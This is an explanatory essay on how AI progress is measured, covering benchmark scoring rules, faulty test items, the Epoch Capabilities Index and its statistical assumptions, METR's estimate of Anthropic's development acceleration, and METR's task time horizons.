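FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private. Under *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason and run Python code before it submits an answer. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none. The model must finish within a million tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

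Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) shows how much such rules can change a single model's score. On Tiers 1–3, the larger and easier part of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25% with a limit of 100,000 tokens and 29% with a limit of 1 million. It had exceeded the lower limit on only 3% of problems, so part of the difference was probably luck. Over 32 runs with the higher limit, it solved 46% of the problems at least once.

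A percentage score has a clear unit, one benchmark task completed under set rules, but the skill the benchmark is named after is not measured in that unit. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix, and the grader runs tests that the model can't see. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review fixes that the grader had passed, and found that many were not good enough to merge. So a model that scores 80% passes twice as many tasks as one that scores 40%, but it may not produce twice as many usable fixes or be twice as good at software engineering.

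The scoring formula can also change how large an improvement looks. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small puzzle games without instructions, so it must work out the goal as well as reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for a completed level as the number of actions a person needs divided by the number the model needs, squared and capped. A model that takes four times as many actions as a person gets 6.25%, and one that takes twice as many gets 25%. Without the squaring, they would get 25% and 50%, so the same improvement would double the score instead of quadrupling it. Squaring the ratio is a reasonable way to penalise trial and error, but it also changes the shape of the curve on a chart of scores over time.

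### Scores near zero and near 100%

Each rise in this table is nine percentage points, so they all look the same on a chart.

| Rise in score | Change in correct answers | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | ten times as many | 9% fewer |
| 45% to 54% | 20% more | 16% fewer |
| 90% to 99% | 10% more | 90% fewer |

A test has a floor effect when it is so hard that models of different ability all score near zero, and a ceiling effect when it is so easy that they all score near 100%.

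When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Very different performances could produce that score. In a game with five levels, the first level carries a fifteenth of the weight, so a model that completes only that level, with twice as many actions as a person, gets 1.7% for the game. A model would average 0.5% if it did this in 30% of the games, or if it earned about a quarter of the credit in one of the 55 games, and scored nothing in the rest.

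Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly after staying near zero in spring, so the flat line in spring was not evidence of slow progress. OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, and anyone who extended the line from there would have forecast more scores near zero. By the end of July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

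The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4, originally a set of 50 research-level problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026). In between, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Over the same period, Epoch raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, graded GPT-5 Pro by hand from a web app with a search tool, and replaced the problem set with a corrected one in June 2026. These changes make the exact slope unreliable, but they can hardly account for the whole rise.

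The Tier 4 line now has to flatten, because a score of 97.6% matches 40 of the 41 private problems in the corrected set and even a far better model could gain only one more. The same model did poorly on a harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved mathematical conjectures, with a budget of $300 for each, and GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). A forecaster could therefore conclude that progress has stopped or that it has barely started, depending on whether they looked only at Tier 4 or only at the Erdős problems.

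### When steady progress looks sudden

All-or-nothing grading can by itself make a curve stay flat and then rise sharply. In a rough model by Epoch, for example, solving a problem takes ten steps, and a single mistake makes the final answer wrong.

| Success rate per step | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the whole problem | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 90.4% |

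A model that improves by ten points per step seems to make no progress at first and then to leap ahead.

This arithmetic was central to a dispute about larger language models. In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities", meaning that on some tasks models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the scoring had produced many of these jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts that they replotted the results with measures that change gradually, such as the model's average prediction error, and the curves became mostly smooth. They also found no emergence on most of the metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. They accepted that some real jumps might exist.

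The test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to identify a jump was questionable. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most readers would call the last step a jump, but it falls below the test's threshold. The survey also cites tasks, such as modular arithmetic, where Wei and colleagues had found discontinuities even with continuous measures.

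*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams throughout training, scoring them on both accuracy and the probability they gave the correct answer. Both measures began to improve only after the model's general prediction error had fallen below a certain level, so partial credit does not always remove the flat stretch. But equal increases in a continuous measure need not reflect equal gains in ability, so how sharply the curve bends still depends partly on the scale.

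*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports results that are harder to explain by the choice of scale. Small models were trained on addition many times, with only the random starting point changed. Even on a continuous measure, the results formed two clusters, roughly the models that had learned the task and those that had not. Stretching the scale can change the distance between the clusters, but it can't put models between them.

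Only some jumps in benchmark scores come from the way answers are graded. A forecaster who sees scores flat at zero should look for a measure that gives partial credit, because scores on that measure may already be rising. An all-or-nothing score can still be the right one for users, since a bank transfer with nine of ten digits correct is useless.

### One model, two scores

On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize published two results for it on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives all models the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes they write. The higher score came from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

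With the OpenAI features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result on the standard harness. Astra was also cheaper to run with the features, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on the same two features. Until then, the model lost its private reasoning after every move.

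OpenAI argues that customers use the model with its own harness, so a test without those features understates what they can get. ARC Prize wants a shared interface so that models from different companies are comparable, and it expects a truly general system to manage without special help. It worries most about harnesses built for particular games. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without such a harness and 97.1% with one, while in another it scored 0% both ways. Both positions are reasonable because the tests measure different things, and ARC Prize now reports both scores.

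A time series of benchmark scores has to use the same harness throughout. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses, and only Sol's was from the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% with 7.8%, and notes that TNW's own launch coverage used the mismatched pair. Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol on the standard harness, and the change of harness added the other 37 points in the mismatched comparison.

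### Faulty questions

If a benchmark has wrong answer keys or unfair tests, the highest score a model can get by answering correctly is below 100%, and nobody knows how far below until someone checks. When Epoch released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025, it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. Its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them.

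Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. The true ceiling may have been higher, since only some errors cause correct answers to be marked wrong. For example, in January 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded a wording mistake in one of the public problems. Several models had correctly solved the problem as worded and got no credit.

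Faulty tasks may also explain an apparent slowdown in coding progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests, for example, required a function name that the task description never mentioned. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score about 84%, which is only about three points above the best score.

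Models can score above such a ceiling if they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning drew on release notes that described the change. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Epoch AI once judged the benchmark's error rate to be relatively low, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

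OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If every broken task rejected correct work, legitimate solutions could score only about 70%. The best score is higher, so models must have passed some of the broken tasks. One reason is that some tests accept incomplete fixes.

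A developer's access to benchmark questions does not always inflate its models' scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen. A leak would have produced the opposite pattern, though Epoch did not find the difference statistically significant.

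### Rankings, thresholds and expiry dates

A series of scores supports ranking models on the test if the set-up stays the same and the gaps are larger than chance would produce. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% on Tier 4 by solving one more problem than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a lead that Epoch called statistically insignificant.

A series of scores can also show that models have crossed a threshold, if someone stated the threshold and the harness beforehand. ARC Prize had said that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human efficiency on games it had never seen. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when it ran with OpenAI's features, but it fell well short on the standard harness. ARC Prize had also said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it did not claim that Astra was generally intelligent.

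Finally, scores can show when a test became saturated, meaning that the best models all did so well that it no longer separated them. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as clearly saturated. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, and ARC-AGI-3 about six months under the more generous harness. A test's life depends on how wide a range of difficulty its designers covered and how hard developers worked on that kind of task, as well as on the pace of progress, so the shorter life alone doesn't show that progress sped up.

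A benchmark can be informative even if it eventually saturates. ARC Prize's strongest argument for its first benchmark is that scores stayed low for years while models grew, then rose quickly when reasoning models arrived, which showed when a change happened that other tests had missed. But scores start near zero again on each replacement test, and putting old and new scores on one line requires a statistical model of how hard each test is.

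## Composite capability indexes

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical model of this kind. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted to track progress for longer than any single benchmark can before it saturates. Epoch AI applies the method to newer data and reports scores on a different numerical scale.

### From many scores to one number

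The method rests on a single equation:

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ, known in item response theory as a link function, turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

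On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% is 2 units above the benchmark and a model that scores 27% is 1 unit below it, so the two are 3 units apart. If the slope is 2, scores rise twice as sharply with capability, and the same scores put the models only 1.5 units apart. A steeper benchmark separates models more sharply, but over a narrower range of ability.

Models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two. Suppose the old benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

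| | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 27% | none | −1 |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| Late model | none | 88% | 5 |

The middle model's score on the old benchmark puts its capability at 2. The model scores 27% on the new benchmark, which puts it 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. The late model is 2 units above that difficulty, at 5. The early and late models are therefore 6 units apart, even though they have no benchmark in common.

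We can't determine from the middle model alone whether the new benchmark's slope is 1. If it is 2, the new benchmark's difficulty is 2.5 and the late model's capability is 3.5, so the step from the middle model to the late one shrinks from 3 units to 1.5. To estimate the slope, we need at least two models of known capability on the new benchmark, and in practice more, because scores are noisy.

The real calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, or roughly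 seven benchmarks per model.

Benchmark scores can't determine where the capability scale's zero is or how large its unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if we halve all the capabilities and difficulties and double all the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore assigned WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, while on Epoch's current scale GPT-5 has 150. Ratios of these numbers are meaningless because the zero is arbitrary, as it is for Celsius temperatures.

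The best argument for the index is that it gets a lot right with few inputs. The equation contains no dates or computing power, yet the best models' index scores rise in a nearly straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year. The rankings also broadly match what users say about the models. The fitted numbers explain an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results, and 71% on those with more than 25.

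Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than its composite score predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, in which he found a second dimension that he named "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. One number summarises these models fairly well, but the scores for a particular skill are more useful to someone who mainly needs that skill.

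The index also differs from ordinary item response theory in using each benchmark's average score instead of the answers to individual questions. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice, even though the models and questions were the same.

### Are equal steps equal gains?

We can compare rates of progress only if a point on the index represents the same gain at the bottom as at the top. Gregory Lewis argues that the choice of link function settles this by assumption. Suppose three models score 50%, 88.1% and 98.2% on the same benchmark. The logistic function makes the two steps between them equal. A link function based on the normal distribution, which is also common in psychology, makes the second step 22% smaller than the first. The asymmetric complementary log-log function makes it 43% smaller.

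The choice matters less when an index includes many benchmarks, since most models score in the middle range of at least one. Lewis considers it a minor problem by itself. It can change the relative size of two small steps, such as those between successive versions of Gemini, but the overall picture changes little.

To show how little of that picture depends on distances, he replaced every model's ECI with its rank. The ranks correlate with the ECI at about 0.97, and the two charts look alike. A roughly straight line on the chart is therefore weak evidence for the spacing of the scale. The correlation doesn't show that the index contains only ranks, since thermometer readings taken at every tenth degree would correlate perfectly with their ranks and still be proper temperatures.

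Lewis points out that ranks would be a terrible measure of speed. A laboratory that releases one greatly improved model raises the top rank by one, but releasing the same improvement in a hundred small updates raises it by a hundred. The ECI mostly avoids this problem, because intermediate releases don't change the last model's benchmark scores.

More seriously, the equation gives every benchmark the same curve, only shifted and stretched. On any benchmark, a rise from 88% to 95% counts about as much as one from 22% to 42%. Real benchmarks don't all fit this curve. Guessing gives a score of 25% on a test with four options per question. On a test with faulty questions, a good model and a much better one may both reach the same ceiling, and the benchmark will then place them at the same capability.

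Mokken scaling, a method from psychometrics, does not assume a common curve. It requires only that better test-takers tend to do better on every item, but it recovers only the order of the test-takers. The distances on the ECI therefore come from the assumption about the curve and are only as trustworthy as that assumption.

Even if the equation fitted perfectly, we could rewrite it. Let *A* = e^*C* and *B* = e^*D*. Then

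score = *A*^*α* / (*A*^*α* + *B*^*α*)

Using *A* instead of *C* gives exactly the same predicted score for every model on every benchmark. But *C* rises linearly by 0.55 units a year, while *A* grows by 73% a year and doubles about every 15 months. So we can't determine from benchmark scores alone whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially.

A unit of *C* would have a clear meaning if all benchmarks had the same slope. If that slope were 1, each extra unit would multiply a model's odds of success by about 2.7 on every benchmark. This equal-slope case is the Rasch model. Chess ratings work the same way, with 400 extra Elo points multiplying a player's odds by ten against any opponent. When slopes differ, the effect of a unit depends on the benchmark, multiplying the odds by about 2.7 if the slope is 1 and by about 7.4 if it is 2. Even with equal slopes, as Lewis notes, the scale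 would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which may not be proportional to anything we care about.

Benchmark designers also aim their tests at the models available at the time. If each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability, a small improvement can still produce a large rise in score, even if AI progress is slowing down. The slope is supposed to correct for this, but the correction works only if every benchmark has the same curve and enough models have been tested on both the old benchmarks and the new ones.

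Schools face a similar problem when they link tests for different ages to measure how much pupils learn. Lewis describes the results as notoriously dependent on the method, so that the same children's learning can seem to speed up or slow down as they get older. Test publishers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas Epoch has about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

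Thin data make individual steps uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If we take GPT-5's score of 150 as exact, Gemini 3 Pro leads by between 1.5 and 8.4 points. We can be fairly confident that Gemini 3 Pro scores higher, but not about how much higher.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting two connected straight lines to the best models' scores, with the meeting point estimated from the data. The lines met at April 2024. The slope was 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 afterwards, or 1.95 times as steep. Epoch AI likewise reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024, and cites a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024 as a second sign.

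When Ho and colleagues ran their method for detecting acceleration on artificial data that had none, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. The acceleration it found in the real data, a factor of 1.95, also fell just short of the factor of 2 that they had set as their threshold.

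Epoch explains the bend by the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The dates match only roughly, since OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, came out five months after the fitted bend. But with so few record-setting models, a program can easily misplace a bend by a few months.

Lewis thinks a change in the benchmarks could have bent the line. From 2024 onwards, researchers published many new benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which reasoning models are good at. If the mix of tests shifts towards the strengths of the newest models, the index rises faster even if general ability doesn't. He calls this a rotation of the axis, and would expect it to raise the new models' fitted capability and give the new benchmarks steeper slopes. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards do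 have steeper slopes, on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values.

But steep slopes alone need not bend the line, because the equation allows for them. The line can bend if the fit underestimates the slopes, as in the example of the middle and late models. Suppose the new benchmarks are twice as steep as the old ones, but the published fit treats them as only 1.5 times as steep. If nothing else in the fit changes, it will overstate gains on the new benchmarks by about a third relative to gains on the old. That would be a large error but still much less than 90%, so by this rough estimate most of the bend would have to come from a changed mix of skills or from real acceleration.

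Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration on three of the four measures it checks: the ECI, an index built only from mathematics benchmarks, and the time horizon. The fourth, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, does not show one.

The mathematics index covers the same subject throughout, so a shift from general knowledge towards mathematics and coding can't explain its bend. An error in the slopes still could, because only one of its four benchmarks, MATH Level 5, dates from before 2024, and that benchmark's slope is 30–40% lower than those of the others. Lewis also thinks the bend is smaller on this index, as he would expect from his explanation, but admits that he may be seeing what he wants to see.

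WeirdML has no join between old and new tests, so a faulty join can't distort its trend. Its steady trend is what Lewis would expect if the 2024 bend came from the tests, but it would also appear if progress sped up in mathematics and coding and not in the skills WeirdML tests. WeirdML is therefore stronger evidence against a general acceleration than for a measurement error. The time horizon is a useful check because it uses different tasks and a different unit, though Lewis argues that it has a similar join.

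A better test would use one benchmark that is easy enough to measure the models of 2022 and hard enough to measure today's. Running the old models on newer benchmarks doesn't help much, because most of their scores would be near zero. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks with a wide enough range of difficulty. It also warns that progress may not have sped up as much outside programming and mathematics, which are natural targets for reinforcement learning because their answers are easy to check.

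Progress in mathematics and coding has probably accelerated somewhat, since the acceleration still appears when the subject is held fixed. The 90% figure is much less certain.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The same questions mattered more in 2026, when METR used an index to estimate whether AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method. Few results link these to Epoch's public data, so scores on the two indexes are not comparable.

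Anthropic had already seen a bend in its index when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how much the size of the bend depends on where the line is allowed to turn. If the line turns at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it turns at the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28, but this larger increase comes largely from one jump of about 8 points in two months.

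Todd wrote that other people's estimates put Mythos Preview on the public index's trend, while Anthropic's version of the index showed about six months of progress in 2.2 months. A commenter replied that both claims came from the same data points, which Anthropic had supplied.

METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, had more data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

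METR estimated that Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a factor of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the newer models, so a chart of public models alone would have understated the acceleration.

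The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in one version of the calculation. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

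METR gave reasons why even this might be too high. The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and AP reports METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like an acceleration. But METR also thought it might be underestimating the acceleration if AI goes on to automate more of the research.

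### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace. METR considered its guess very uncertain and thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Its interviewees described AI mainly as an assistant to human researchers. METR treated informal polls of staff about their own productivity as very weak evidence.

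METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not begun to grow faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration but leaves others. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that increased inputs explain much of it. A company that hires more researchers and gives them more computing power for experiments should make faster progress even if each researcher is no more productive. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* also mentions hiring as a possible cause.

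Part of this dispute is about whether to attribute faster progress to AI or to spending. Running thousands of AI agents takes computing power, so if Anthropic runs ten times as many, one person may credit the AI and another the extra spending. The difference matters a great deal for a forecast, because progress that depends on a growing budget slows down when the budget stops growing, whereas progress from better AI researchers could speed up further progress. To separate the two, we would need to know how much Anthropic's pace would have changed if it had increased its inputs by the same amount but used AI models from a year earlier.

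Readers can't work this out from the published assessment. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. According to Xataka, the redactions cover estimates of acceleration in training, how much progress came from compute, data and algorithms, forecasts for future models, and analysis of several bottlenecks. METR acknowledged that the public "has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal".

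Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing the causes would be commercially damaging and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a serious reason, particularly for anyone worried about the speed of AI development. But a company would also want to withhold this information for ordinary competitive reasons, and outsiders cannot tell how much was removed for which purpose.

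An earlier episode shows why independent access is still valuable. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". The public statement may have been literally true, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close to 2 the estimate was.

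### What "twice as fast" means on an ordinal scale

METR compares how fast Anthropic's models have climbed the index since October 2025 with how fast they climbed before. The two periods cover different stretches of the index, so the comparison works only if a point on the upper stretch represents as much progress as a point on the lower one.

If the index is only ordinal, the bend could be an artefact of its scale. Dividing every gap above the October 2025 level by 1.9 would remove the bend and keep the models in the same order. A change of scale at that point is unlikely to explain the whole bend, because it would be odd for the right scale to change at exactly the level one company had reached in one particular month. But points may gradually become easier to gain towards the top of the index, which could account for some of the bend.

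Other companies' models provide a partial check. If points are easier to gain on the upper stretch, they should be easier for every developer whose models reach it. METR found a factor of 1.4 with all developers included and 1.9 for Anthropic alone. A distortion that affects everyone equally could explain the 1.4, as could a real acceleration across the industry, but the distortion can't explain why Anthropic's factor is higher. Either of METR's two explanations could account for the difference, as could a lead by Anthropic in using AI for research.

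Some claims about speed don't need a scale with equal intervals. Suppose one company takes twelve months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's, and another takes six. The second company is twice as fast over that stretch on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, because both companies start and finish at the same two levels.

The same reasoning applies to AI's contribution to research. If Anthropic reaches a given level in six months with AI's help and would have needed twelve without it, then AI has doubled Anthropic's speed, however we space the scale. This speedup is closer to what people want to know when they ask whether AI is accelerating its own development. But nobody can observe how long the work would have taken without AI. Someone has to estimate it from records of what the researchers, the computing power and the AI each contributed, and Anthropic has redacted much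 of those records.

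## Task time horizons

Unlike a composite index, METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in a unit readers already understand, the time people need for the same tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) calls this capability anchoring, which means expressing an ability that has no unit of its own in units of something outside the test.

Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They applied it to 13 models and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026 (Time Horizon 1.1) and again in November 2026.

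### From tasks to a trend line

METR starts by collecting tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228, mostly in software engineering, and they take people from about a second to 30 hours. A task might be to write a working function or train a classifier, and it comes with written instructions and a program that grades the result as pass or fail. The tasks fall into 79 families of similar items. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family with one task.

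METR then times skilled people on the tasks, typically with about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no valid human times for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

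Each model attempts each task several times, usually eight. How long the model takes does not matter. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to a straight line in log-odds:

log-odds of success = *b* · log₂(*h*/*t*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The slope *b* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. METR estimates *h* and *b* separately for each model.

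Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6.

| Human time for the task | Log-odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 16 hours | −2.4 | 8% |

The same curve gives the 80% horizon. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of 1.39. Since the log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon of 60 minutes, or 12 minutes. If the slope were twice as steep, the 80% horizon would be 27 minutes and the 50% horizon would still be an hour.

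Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR does not use these dates to fit the curves, so the calculation does not force the horizons to rise over time, let alone double at regular intervals. They accept the exponential growth of the horizon as an empirical finding.

### What a one-hour horizon does not mean

In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, Thomas Kwa (2026), one of the method's main authors, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. A one-hour horizon refers to how long a person would take, and a model that succeeds usually finishes much sooner. The first misreading in Kwa's long list is that the model can work alone for an hour.

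A one-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an employer can hand over every job that takes less than an hour. The model in the example fails 23% of 15-minute tasks, and Kwa points out that some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98%. The formula gives this model a 99% horizon of 18 seconds, but METR couldn't check that figure. Kwa estimates that checking it would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than METR has in total. Faulty tasks would also have to be much rarer than one in a hundred. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, the best possible score would be 98%, and every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

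Kwa disagrees with people who read a doubled horizon as a doubling of the work that AI takes over. He argues that a model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take longer. To estimate how much a model speeds up research, he would want records of how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing the remaining work by hand.

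The meaning of a time horizon becomes vaguer as the horizon gets longer. Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that the model replaces a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it does the whole job without any feedback. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, but METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no interaction with a human, so they can't show which reading is right.

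### How firm the numbers are

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the same unusual tasks affect them all, but Kwa sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

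The intervals around time-horizon estimates are wide mostly because METR has few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and none takes more than 30 hours. Running a model eight times on one task gives far less information than running it once on each of eight tasks, because repeated attempts tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated attempts were independent, a model would pass all of them or fail all of them on about 60% of tasks, but the actual figure is 83%.

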